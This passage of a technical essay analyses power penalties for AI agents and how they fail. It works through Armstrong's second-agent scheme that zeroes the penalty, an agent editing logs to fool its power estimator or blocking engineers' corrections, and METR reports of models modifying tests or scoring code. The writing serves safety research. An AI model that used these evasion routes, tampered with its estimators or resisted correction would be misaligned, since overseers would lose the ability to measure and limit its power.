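where *s′* is the next state. If doing nothing is already optimal and the denominator is zero, the agent does nothing.

For the robot two steps from its dock, the first step raises attainable utility from 0.9 to 1, while waiting leaves it at 0.9. The penalty for that step is λ × 0.1 / 0.09, or about 1.1λ. The second step, onto the dock, has no penalty because the agent collects its reward and has no more reward to gain. The robot would set off only if λ is below about 0.8, so the rescaled penalty is still large for harmless work, as it was in the simpler version.

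Turner tested the revised penalty in the 2019 grid with the off-switch. The original agent without a model disabled its switch at any λ up to 1, but with the revised penalty it did so only at a λ of 0.125 or less. This is an improvement, but the agent couldn't build anything in that grid, and Turner left open whether the formula would produce sufficiently mild behaviour in a richer environment.

### Restricting one's own future actions

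Stuart Armstrong replied that an agent could still avoid the penalty by building a second agent. Doing nothing never has a penalty, so once the second agent exists, the first can do nothing forever while the second pursues *R* without restraint. The first agent could be penalized only for building the second, and Armstrong showed how to avoid that penalty.

Suppose building the second agent takes 10 steps, and it then needs 90 steps to take over the network. The first agent programs the second to hold it still for one step before starting the takeover if construction finishes on time, and to start immediately if construction finishes a step late. The takeover then finishes at step 101 whether the first agent builds without pausing (10 + 1 + 90) or pauses for one step during construction (11 + 90). Continuing to build and doing nothing lead to the same attainable utility, so the penalty is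 zero. The scheme delays the takeover by one step, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.4% at γ = 0.996.

Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can escape AUP through a second agent, which is an older objection to measuring only the agent's own ability. Armstrong's example goes further because the measured goal is now the agent's own task, and the attainable utilities include what the second agent will do for that task. The estimates are still exact, but the agent has changed what would happen if it waited.

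Armstrong's general point is that an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its attainable utility at will, even without a second agent, because attainable utility is the value of its best available policy. In one of his grids, an agent has to reach a blue button, and the penalty measures how quickly it could reach a red one. If the agent first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button, because it really has lost the ability to press it.

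With the stepwise baseline, Armstrong's second agent ends up with no restrictions, while some restrictions survive with the never-acted baseline. In another of his grids, the agent has to take a 28-step detour to stay far enough from the red button. A second agent that it doesn't control can take the direct route in 9 steps, since the penalty measures only the first agent's distance from the button. But the second agent must never press the button, because the first agent could then get it pressed just by waiting. The penalty on being able to press the button has become a ban on pressing it, which is a much weaker protection against power.

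Armstrong built these cases by hand in small grids, so they show that such plans exist, but not that a trained agent would find them. Turner largely agreed with him. He wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive, and expected the next loophole to be in how the penalty measures inaction. He noted that none of his other improvements had fixed this problem, and took that as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than the other problems.

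### If the agent doesn't pursue its reward

Turner has since added a warning to his 2020 argument, which treats the reward function as the agent's goal. He now considers this a serious misconception. He thinks reward works more like a setting that determines how strongly each training example changes the network. Training shapes what the agent does, but it doesn't necessarily make reward the agent's goal.

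This weakens the revised penalty, because the argument for it depends on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose training on repairs has produced a maintenance agent that mainly tries to keep its own sessions running. A hidden second account helps with that but doesn't make repairs easier, so the agent's attainable utility for the task reward doesn't change and the revised penalty is zero. The agent has gained power for its actual goal without needing a monitor or a second agent.

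The warning also implies that some of the loopholes are less likely for a policy that has learned from penalized rewards, because such a policy doesn't necessarily look for ways around the penalty. It tends to repeat the kind of behaviour that scored well in training, where it may never have encountered anything like Armstrong's construction.

Over-optimization doesn't depend on what the agent wants, though. The policies that Yang and colleagues trained got worse because training reinforced whatever their judge overrated. Similarly, a system that generates many plans and executes the one with the highest penalized score favors plans whose power it underestimates, even if the network that proposes the plans has no goals.

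## When the agent's actions shape the training of the estimator

An agent that searches against a fixed estimator can only find errors that are already there. If the estimator keeps learning while the agent works, the agent also affects which errors survive, because its behaviour supplies the training data. The updated estimator then sets the penalty for the agent's next action.

### False alarms last and misses don't

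Suppose the maintenance agent has always repaired servers by a slow method, with a task reward of 1.0 and a score of 0.95. A quicker method has a task reward of 1.2 and is just as harmless, with a true attainable utility of 10.5, but the agent estimates 14. That estimate leads to a penalty of 0.40 and a score of 1.2 − 0.40 = 0.80, so the agent never uses the quicker method and never collects the experience that would lower the estimate.

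Now suppose the error goes the other way. The quick method leaves the agent's access open, so its true attainable utility is 16, but the agent estimates it at 10.5. The method scores 1.15 and the agent uses it. Experience can raise the estimate to 16 only after the agent has gained the power. The score then falls to 0.60, and the agent goes back to the slow method.

Psychologists and economists study a similar pattern in people under the name "hot stove effect". A person who has a bad first experience with something avoids it, and so never learns that the first experience was unrepresentative. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that complete avoidance isn't necessary. It's enough that the learner takes fewer samples after a bad first impression. For a power penalty the direction reverses, because a high estimate keeps the agent away. Suppose a learner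 averages *k* observations, then takes *h* more if this average is above the true value plus *c*, and *l* more if it isn't. For normally distributed observations with a standard deviation of σ, the final average is too high by

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(l-h)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}\;e^{-c^2k/2\sigma^2}$$

on average. Say the agent starts with two observations of what keeping the access is worth, and σ is 1.41, so the first average has a standard deviation of 1 around the true value of 16. The agent keeps the access if its estimate is below 14.5, which makes *c* −1.5. If it then collects ten more observations, and otherwise collects one more through occasional exploration, the final estimate is too high by only 0.06. If the true value were 14.5, right at the threshold, the bias would be 0.20. The bias also disappears as the number of observations grows. Bayes' rule removes it on average,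 but Denrell proves that, with normal distributions, most Bayesian learners still end up above the prior average if they sample less after high estimates.

A small upward bias in measured power is probably a safety benefit, but what the agent does before training produces that bias is a bigger concern. In the example with fifty ways of keeping access, each had about a 7% chance of starting with an estimate low enough for the agent to choose it, and on average 3.3 of them do. If one trial corrects an estimate completely, and the company revokes the access after each trial, the agent gains control of the network about three times before its estimator is accurate enough to stop it. With 1,000 ways, it does so about 67 times. If the company doesn't revoke the access, one trial is enough for the agent to keep control, because it is then penalized for handing the access back.

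False alarms can also lead a designer to set λ too low. A designer who notices that the agent never uses the quick, harmless method may lower λ until it does. With an estimate of 14, that requires a λ below 0.57. But the agent keeps its administrator access at any λ below 0.73, so fixing the false alarm this way would also remove the protection.

### When experience doesn't correct an estimate

Even after the agent has gained some power, its estimate may stay too low. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for when an agent acts on a wrong estimate, observes the true value and revises the estimate. This works when a choice leads directly to its reward. But in Q-learning, each update also relies on the agent's own estimate for the next state, which may be just as wrong.

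Suppose that taking control of the network requires three steps: keeping access, logging in to the network controller and changing the routing rules. If the agent has never done the last two, its estimate for holding the access is still about 10.5. However many times it keeps the access, each update pulls the estimate for keeping it towards the same wrong number. The estimate can rise only after the agent has changed the routing rules. Even then, with the simplest form of Q-learning, the new value moves back one step each time the agent goes through the sequence, so it takes three runs to reach the decision about access. An estimator that learns this way may learn the value of power only after the agent has used it.

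Kumar and colleagues found that the problem can be severe when a neural network replaces the table of values. In one test, the network's errors often grew in the states the agent visited most. They also proved that in some worlds with $2^H$ states, the number of updates Q-learning needs when it trains on the agent's own experience grows at least as fast as $\gamma^{-H}$, even though the network could represent the right values almost perfectly. Their remedy gives more weight to training examples whose next-state values are probably accurate. On several robotics tasks, this method reached a final success rate 50% higher than that of a standard algorithm. But it only reweights experience the agent already has, so it can't add the logins the agent never tried.

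Turner and colleagues' convergence proof avoids both problems by assuming that the agent explores forever. Exploring a harmless action takes a little time, but exploring an action that brings power means occasionally taking that power.

### When an agent gains from changing its estimator

The effects described so far don't require the agent to have any incentive to influence its estimator. But an agent that plans ahead might infer that its current behaviour affects its later penalties.

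Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse incentives of this kind with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards and circles represent everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the effect along it might be zero.

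Everitt and colleagues study rewards whose formula can change during the agent's life. A power penalty is part of the reward, so a learning estimator fits their analysis, and the path looks like this:

today's action → training data → tomorrow's estimator → tomorrow's penalty

Whether the agent benefits from this path depends on how it plans. Suppose the maintenance agent can edit the log that trains its estimator, so that tomorrow the estimate for keeping access will be 10.5 instead of 16. Editing the log doesn't make the agent better at controlling the network, so the penalty for the edit is about zero. In a second case, the estimator already wrongly values keeping access at 11 because it leaves out the second network. Engineers are about to correct it, and the agent could block the correction.

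| How the agent plans | Gain from falsifying an accurate estimator | Gain from blocking a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the penalties it will actually receive | 1.35 − 0.95 = 0.40 | 1.30 − 0.95 = 0.35 |
| Scores the future with today's estimator, but expects to act on tomorrow's | 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 | 1.30 − 0.95 = 0.35 |
| Scores the future with today's estimator, and plans as if it will go on using it | 0 | 0 |

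An agent that predicts its future penalties gains in both cases. An agent that scores the future with today's estimator gains nothing from a falsified one, because today's estimator still assigns 0.80 to keeping the access. But if it expects its later choices to follow the new estimator, it has a reason to protect the old one, even from the engineers. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering". TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency to change plans when one's objective changes. The "TI-ignoring" agent in the last row leaves the estimator alone.

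One example of the difference is a grid in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward function directly. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds earn rewards, then collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct it and collects diamonds.

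The TI-ignoring design looks best for a power penalty, because designers will want to correct the estimator and the agent has no incentive to resist. It would also be easy to build if Everitt and colleagues are right that Q-learning may naturally behave this way. But the agent has no incentive to protect the estimator either. If the training log is filling up the disk, the maintenance agent may delete it to finish the repair.

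The result also depends on the estimator being private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if people read the estimator's output. Suppose the company displays measured power on a dashboard and gives the agent more permissions when the number stays low. The agent then has a reason to lower the number, regardless of how it scores its future.

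### Does a false world model help the agent?

Naiff and Goel compare this problem with reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its reward signal. They think the incentive to tamper with one's own world model is "even greater", because this tampering helps the agent achieve goals in the real world. An agent that fools its power penalty can then take the access and use it, whereas fixing its reward at the maximum gets it only a high reward.

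The argument overlooks how a false model affects the agent's planning. Suppose the maintenance agent uses one model both to plan repairs and to calculate the penalty, and it makes that model predict that administrator access is useless. The estimated utility of keeping the access falls from 16 to 10.5, and the penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.05. But the model also stops predicting the 0.4 of extra task reward, which came from quicker repairs in future. Keeping the access now scores 1.0 − 0.05 = 0.95, the same as handing it back.

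A more selective falsehood gives the agent a higher score. If the model predicts that the access works only on the faulty server, the quicker repairs remain in the plan and the penalty still falls to 0.05. The score is then 1.35, and the agent loses nothing unless a later task needs the other servers. More generally, the agent benefits from the falsehood as long as it loses less than 0.40 in task reward. The size of that loss depends on how many of the facts behind the penalty the agent also needs for its work.

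If a separate part of the system calculates the penalty, distorting that part may not harm the agent's planning. An agent that could alter the separate Q-network in SafeLife, for example, would lower its penalties without making its planning worse. So Naiff and Goel's claim is strongest for a separate estimator that the agent can alter, and much weaker for a single model used for both planning and penalties. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that an agent has less reason to corrupt its observations if it needs them to act.

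This is a reason to calculate the penalty from the model that the agent plans with. Earlier sections gave reasons against doing so, because the agent's own model makes its plans look unsurprising and shares its blind spots. A shared model also protects only the facts that the task uses, and the task may never need the abilities that worry designers most.

### Utilities that depend on the model

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make accurate beliefs valuable to an agent. He was responding to the problem of the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent write its own observations. An agent whose utility depends only on what it observes will use the box to show itself whatever scores highest. Hibbard instead has the agent learn a model of its environment, and calculates utility from the state of the world that the agent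 infers using that model.

In his first example, the world consists of three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips unexpectedly. The agent sees two variables and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it has to infer. It can also overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because it would then miss the unexpected flips and guess less accurately. In a second example, the agent's average utility would fall from 0.875 to 0.5 if it blinded itself.

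Hibbard points out that the argument fails in a deterministic world, because an agent with an accurate model of such a world can predict everything without observing it. He also gives two examples, not a general proof. The designer has to describe the relevant part of the world well enough for the agent to find it in its learned model. A goal such as control of "the network" can fail to meet this requirement, as it did when the agent discovered a second network.

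A power penalty can reverse the incentive to stay informed. Hibbard's agent watches the world because knowledge helps it gain utility, but knowledge often also lets an agent do more. Suppose the agent next to the locked control cabinet finds a note that it expects to contain the code, and someone is about to shred the note. Reading the note would raise the agent's attainable utility from 0.0001 to 1, so the penalty discourages the agent from reading it.

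The agent still benefits from learning other facts. Suppose the maintenance agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its access also opens the second network. Keeping the access then has an expected score of 1.05. If the agent can check first, it will return the access if it opens the second network (0.95) and keep it if it doesn't (1.30), for an average of 1.125. An accurate estimator helps the agent here because it scores both outcomes correctly. The agent therefore has a reason to find out how much power an option brings, but not to acquire knowledge that would itself give it power.

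*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* raises a more basic objection to relying on utilities over states. The 2016 paper constructs a utility function over world states that still rewards self-deception, because the state includes the agent's own corrupted sensor and utility is highest when that sensor is stuck at its maximum. The equivalent mistake for a power penalty would be to define the penalty as whatever number the estimator produces. The agent's model would then include the estimator, and the agent would prefer a world in which the estimator is stuck at zero. The designer has to define the penalty by what the agent could do to the network, as represented in the agent's model.

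That representation can also change. Everitt and colleagues consider a reward function that reads the agent's internal beliefs directly. Suppose the pair (0.9, 0.1) means 90% confidence that the access has expired. After retraining, the model might use (0.1, 0.9) for the same belief, and a penalty that still reads the first number would treat the agent as only 10% confident. This can happen without tampering. An agent that expects to act on the retrained model also has a reason to prevent the retraining, so a design meant to protect the estimator can lead the agent to resist learning.

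Hibbard proves that an agent won't change its own utility function if it makes only changes that are strict improvements and the environment can't read or alter its program. The second condition fails for a maintenance agent that runs on the servers it maintains. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adds a utility function that judges outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. A designer could similarly judge tomorrow's power with today's estimator, as in the last two rows of the table above.

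### Taking the agent's influence out of the path

A designer can also prevent the agent's behaviour from affecting the estimator, without changing how the agent plans. One proposal from Everitt and colleagues is to use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. For the maintenance agent, this could be the estimator that the company would have now if its old maintenance script had been doing the repairs all along. The agent can't affect that estimator, so it gains nothing from editing logs.

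The drawback is that the estimator learns only what would have come up under the script. If the script never touches the second network, the estimate for keeping access stays at 11 and the agent keeps it, with a score of 1.30. If engineers discovered the problem and corrected the real estimator, the agent would still keep access, because they would never have made the correction under the script. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may ignore real updates for this reason.

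Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that treats the training data as evidence about a quantity it can't change, which here would be its real power. Such an agent would disregard records it had faked, but the designer has to specify in advance how evidence relates to real power, which nobody observes directly. The agent may also seek more evidence than people are willing to give. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user.

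A designer could also collect the estimator's data separately, for example by letting an exploratory program take administrator access in a test copy of the network. The agent's avoidance would then no longer stop false alarms from being corrected, and the estimator could learn from mistakes without the agent first making them on the real network. But the estimator would lose the corrective feedback that comes from seeing what the agent does. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests learning from someone else's experience by pairing two agents. One acts and learns as usual, while the other trains on the same batches of data in the same order but acts only in tests. The second agent learns less well. For a power penalty, the errors that matter are those in situations the agent reaches, which an independent explorer may never encounter.

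### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) still trains the agent on data it collects itself, but separates the feedback from the action it takes. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. It learns only from the rating. The ratings already account for long-term consequences, so the agent only tries to maximise the next one.

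Suppose keeping the access also corrupts the feedback channel and adds 0.5 to every rating that follows. An ordinary agent that keeps the access receives 0.80 + 0.5 = 1.30, compared with 0.95 for returning it, so it learns to keep it. Under decoupling, the extra 0.5 arrives whenever the agent has just kept the access, whichever action it asked about. If it keeps the access in a share *q* of cases, the average ratings are

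$$\text{keep: } 0.80+0.5q \qquad \text{return: } 0.95+0.5q$$

Returning the access stays ahead by 0.15 for any *q*. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that any corruption adding the same amount to every rating leaves the average learning update unchanged.

Tampering with a power estimator probably wouldn't affect all actions equally. Suppose it lowers only the penalty for keeping access, from 0.60 to 0.05. If the agent tampers a fraction *q* of the time, the average rating for keeping access is 0.80 + 0.55*q*, while the rating for returning it stays at 0.95. Keeping access is therefore rated higher once *q* passes 27%. An agent that tampers less often than that would learn to stop, and one that tampers more often would learn to do it always. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption.

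Researchers tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Each agent received its feedback as a number, represented by the distance between two blocks that the agents could push or throw.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned penalty for tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval ratings for the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
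| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Trained on the true rewards, without blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The ranges cover two learning algorithms. The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate at which agents knock into them by accident. The better of the two decoupled agents matched that rate. However, the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, and designers of a power penalty have no such source of ratings.

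The second row is the most relevant to power penalties because it tests a penalty that depends on a learned detector. When tested on an agent that hadn't trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Do trained systems tamper?

The diagrams describe agents that pursue reward, so Turner's warning applies here too. A trained system doesn't necessarily care about its reward or the estimator behind it. A maintenance agent that never edited a training log during training has had no chance to learn that editing one increases its reward.

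The apple experiments partly support this objection. The agents that learned from ratings of their own actions tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples. But the same experiments show that tampering doesn't require a plan or an interest in the signal. If the agent stumbles on an action that raises its score, training makes that action more frequent. The objection is therefore somewhat reassuring about elaborate schemes that an agent would never hit on by chance, but much less so about a training log in a folder that the agent uses every day.

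Later evidence comes from language models in more realistic settings. The policies described in the previous section, which learned to pad their explanations for a flawed check, could not change the scorer they were exploiting. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that some of the newest models had also raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. In August 2026, it reported that OpenAI agents that misbehaved during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

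METR's reports show that some current agents treat the process that scores them as part of the environment they can act on. The reports don't show that models try to influence their own training, because an evaluation's scorer isn't necessarily the signal that trained the model. None of the agents in the reports had a power penalty, but an agent with one would have a similar opportunity if it could access the estimator's data. Editing that data would also count as harmless under the penalty, as long as the auxiliary goals don't cover control of the estimator.

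## Raising the penalty when the estimate is uncertain

Most of the failures so far involve an estimate of power that is too low. A designer can't remove every error, but she can choose whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. Pessimism means acting on the less favourable end of the range of plausible values wherever the estimator is uncertain. For a power penalty, that means assuming a large gain in power.

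### Which end of the range is the cautious one

Researchers developed much of today's cautious reinforcement learning for offline settings, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try actions out. If the agent overestimates the value of an action that is rare in the records, it can't discover the mistake. Offline methods therefore lower their value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

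The same treatment weakens a power penalty. Suppose the maintenance agent correctly estimates that keeping its access is worth 16, with a standard deviation of 1, and has no uncertainty about the values of waiting and of returning the access. An offline method that subtracts two standard deviations lowers the 16 to 14. The penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the score rises to 1.00, and the agent keeps the access. The method's cautious estimate of how well the agent could do at the auxiliary goal understates the agent's power.

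A power penalty needs the largest plausible gain, which combines a high value after the action with a low value for waiting. (AUP also penalizes losses, and for an action that reduces power the two ends swap.)

The closest existing practice is in safe reinforcement learning, where a second value function, the cost critic, estimates future harm. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that cost critics' estimates tend to be too low, the opposite of the overestimation in Q-learning, because the critics learn from the minimum of several noisy estimates. It proposes training several critics and comparing their mean estimate plus *k* standard deviations with the safety limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the agent's memory of past costs to raise estimates mainly in high-cost regions, because underestimates there encourage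 the agent to keep exploring.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the opposite approach, deliberately exploring with a low estimate of cost so that caution doesn't stop the agent from learning. With a power penalty, the equivalent would be an agent that takes access to find out how much power it brings.

### An upper estimate from an ensemble

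An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same thing from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little, so the spread of their answers is a rough measure of ignorance. For each member *m*, the estimator calculates the difference between an action and doing nothing:

$$d_m(a)=\hat Q_m(s,a)-\hat Q_m(s,\varnothing)$$

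If $\bar d$ is the mean of these differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation, the cautious penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{|\bar d(a)|+k\,s_d(a)}{\hat Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

With several auxiliary goals, the designer does this for each goal and averages the results.

Both values in each difference have to come from the same member. Suppose three members estimate the value of waiting at 9, 10 and 11, and of the honest repair at 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5. The repair adds 0.5 in every member, so the penalty is 0.05. If the designer took the highest value for the repair and the lowest for waiting, the gain would appear to be 2.5 and the penalty would be 0.25. Even waiting would have a penalty of 0.20, because 11 minus 9 is 2. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for comparing two plans has a similar weakness. It subtracts a separate error limit for each plan, so the limits add up even where the errors would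 cancel. With an ensemble of world models, the designer should also run both simulations in the same model with the same chance events, so that a simulated storm hits both.

The table applies a margin of two standard deviations to the maintenance agent. The agent again has fifty versions of keeping the access, with independent errors. λ is 1, and waiting is worth exactly 10. The example assumes that the ensemble's spread matches the real size of its errors.

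| Margin | Standard deviation for returning access | Standard deviation for keeping access | Score for returning | Average score for keeping | Chance that the agent keeps access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 97% |
| Two standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.2% |
| Two standard deviations | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 97% |
| Two standard deviations | 5 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.60 | almost 100% |

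In the second row, the agent keeps the access only if an estimate is at least 3.5 too low, which rarely happens even in fifty attempts. Setting λ to 2 had the same effect in the earlier example, but it doubled every penalty, while the margin doesn't raise the penalty for well-understood actions.

The protection disappears in the third row. The agent is equally uncertain about returning the access, so both options carry the same margin and it cancels. The fourth row is worse because the honest repair now scores less than doing nothing. Keeping the access still scores 0.60, so the agent does that. The margin works only if the estimates are more certain for harmless actions than for those that bring power. That is a reasonable expectation for routine repairs, which the agent has carried out many times, but not for new kinds of repair.

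The penalty's effect also depends on how the ensemble is trained. Many algorithms train all members towards one shared cautious target, such as the mean minus one standard deviation of their values for the next state. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this can make the estimates optimistic instead. A network generalises between situations, so raising its output in one place can lower it in another. With a shared target, the margin subtracted for caution passes through this process as if it were part of the reward, and can end up raising the estimate. In 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems, the estimate meant to be pessimistic was effectively optimistic.

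They fix this by giving each member its own target and applying the margin only at the end, where a standard deviation can't be negative. The same reasoning applies when the margin is added, as a power penalty requires. Members that share most of their network take less compute, but Ghasemipour and colleagues found that such members couldn't match fully separate ones on difficult tasks.

### Margins for errors in a world model

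A designer who calculates attainable utility from a world model can put the margin on the model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, did this for offline learning. They subtract from each reward a multiple κ of *u*, an upper limit on how far the model's prediction for that action is from the truth. With a large enough κ, no plan can score more in the adjusted model than it would really achieve. Adding the term instead gives a limit in the other direction by the same argument:

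$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_t-\kappa u_t)\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_t+\kappa u_t)\Big]$$

Here *P* is the real world and $\hat P$ is the model. Offline learning uses the left half. A power penalty would use the right half for the state after the action and the left half for the state after waiting.

The guaranteed limits are very wide. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the model misplaces 0.5% of the probability, the adjustment κ*u* is 0.99 per step, almost as large as the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues therefore choose κ by trial and replace *u* with the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble predicts for the next state, a substitute they say has no theoretical guarantee.

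A member's predicted standard deviation can also be the wrong measure, because it describes how random that member expects the outcome to be, not how much the members disagree. If one member is sure that administrator access opens the second network and another is sure that it doesn't, both standard deviations may be small. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an alternative that uses the largest difference between any two members' predictions, which would capture this disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents disagreement as the typical measure for methods of this kind.

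In Yu and colleagues' tests on recorded movements of simulated robots, the penalty improved the results on 11 of 12 datasets. The agent could still learn behavior that went beyond the recordings. A robot that learned to jump from recordings of running reached a return of 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it, compared with 1,809 for the best recording.

### Raising estimates where the policy wants to go

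Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make an agent cautious without measuring uncertainty. They adapt conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions the current policy favors and raises those of actions in the recorded data. They apply the same adjustment with the sign reversed to the estimated probability of failure, so the critic overestimates the danger of actions the policy favors. At each step, the agent carries out a proposed action only if its estimated danger is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws another, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.

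This suits a power penalty because a policy tends to favor actions whose power the estimator has underestimated. In the maintenance example, the penalty would rise for new ways of keeping access but stay low for routine repairs, which are common in the records.

In five simulated robotics tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier approaches. An ensemble-based critic also brought failures close to zero, but later in training. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, quite a few failures occurred, mostly early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate fell below the threshold after about 500 episodes.

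The critic also learns from a signal that marks each time the robot falls or drops into a trap. A power penalty has no such signal, because nothing in the company's systems reports that the agent has become able to control the network.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler method with the same aim. It screens actions using the highest estimate from four cost critics, so one critic that underestimates the cost can't make a dangerous action look safe. The paper calls this a heuristic. The critics learn from the higher of two critics' estimates, and if all four share that target, Ghasemipour and colleagues' warning could apply to them.

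### The worst case over many world models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that needs no measure of power. The agent considers a very large collection of world models and updates the probability of each from experience. At each step, it selects models, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

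Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent becomes more likely to hand a decision to the mentor as the mentor's expected advantage grows. It always hands over the decision if every option has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent probably never becomes the first to cause something that has never happened before, such as someone gaining control of the whole network. For any such event, the collection includes both the true model of the world and a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can favour one model over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models considered, and any plan that causes the event has a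 worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

If *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the twin's probability relative to it, the chance that the agent ever causes the event on its own is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

With *w* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.01, keeping this below 5% requires a β of at least 0.9999995. The requirement is easier to meet if the agent first watches the mentor for a long time, which raises the probability it assigns to the true model.

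It's enough that a program within certain limits on time and memory could detect the event from the history, so nobody has to define it or even recognise it when it happens. The agent also does more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

Nobody can run this agent except with a very simple collection of models. The proof also requires the collection to include a true model of the world, and the guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as its mentor holds only in the long run. The theorem protects only against unprecedented events, and the history that defines an event records actions, observations and rewards, but not who chose the actions. So if the mentor once kept administrator access for convenience, the theorem doesn't protect against the agent keeping it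 too.

### Errors that every member shares

Cohen and Hutter's proof works because the collection always includes a model in which the unprecedented event is a disaster, but an ensemble of five neural networks trained on the same logs includes no such model. If none of the five represents the second network, all five assign a value of 11 to keeping the access. Their spread is then zero, so the margin is zero and the score is 1.30 for any *k*.

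Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share from their scores alone. They study groups of judges that score a language model's answers, but the argument is general. If an answer's true quality is higher by some amount and every judge's error is lower by the same amount, the scores stay the same. Identical scores of 11 therefore fit a true value of 11 with no error as well as a true value of 16 with a shared error of −5. Telling these cases apart takes a measurement from outside the group, and random noise in that measurement looks exactly like a shared error.

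Partly shared errors also make the margin too small. If each of *J* members has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error and the expected variance among the members are

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

As the correlation ρ rises, the average gets worse while the members agree more. With five members, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the average's error has a standard deviation of 0.96, but the spread is only about 0.28. Adding two standard deviations of spread therefore raises the estimate by 0.57, whereas two standard deviations of the actual error would be 1.9. With fifty versions of keeping access, the chance that the agent keeps it is roughly half, instead of 1.2%. Adding members doesn't help much, since at ρ = 0.9 the average of even a thousand is barely more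 accurate than one independent estimate.

Searching makes this worse, because the agent's score improves when the members agree on a low value. Afrin and Shihab show that the chosen option's average score can exceed its true quality by an amount that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln K}$, where *K* is the number of options compared. This growth is slow, but it eventually exceeds any fixed margin. Even if the spread is accurate, as in the second row of the table, an agent that tries about 3,000 versions has an even chance of getting past the margin, as it did when λ was 2.

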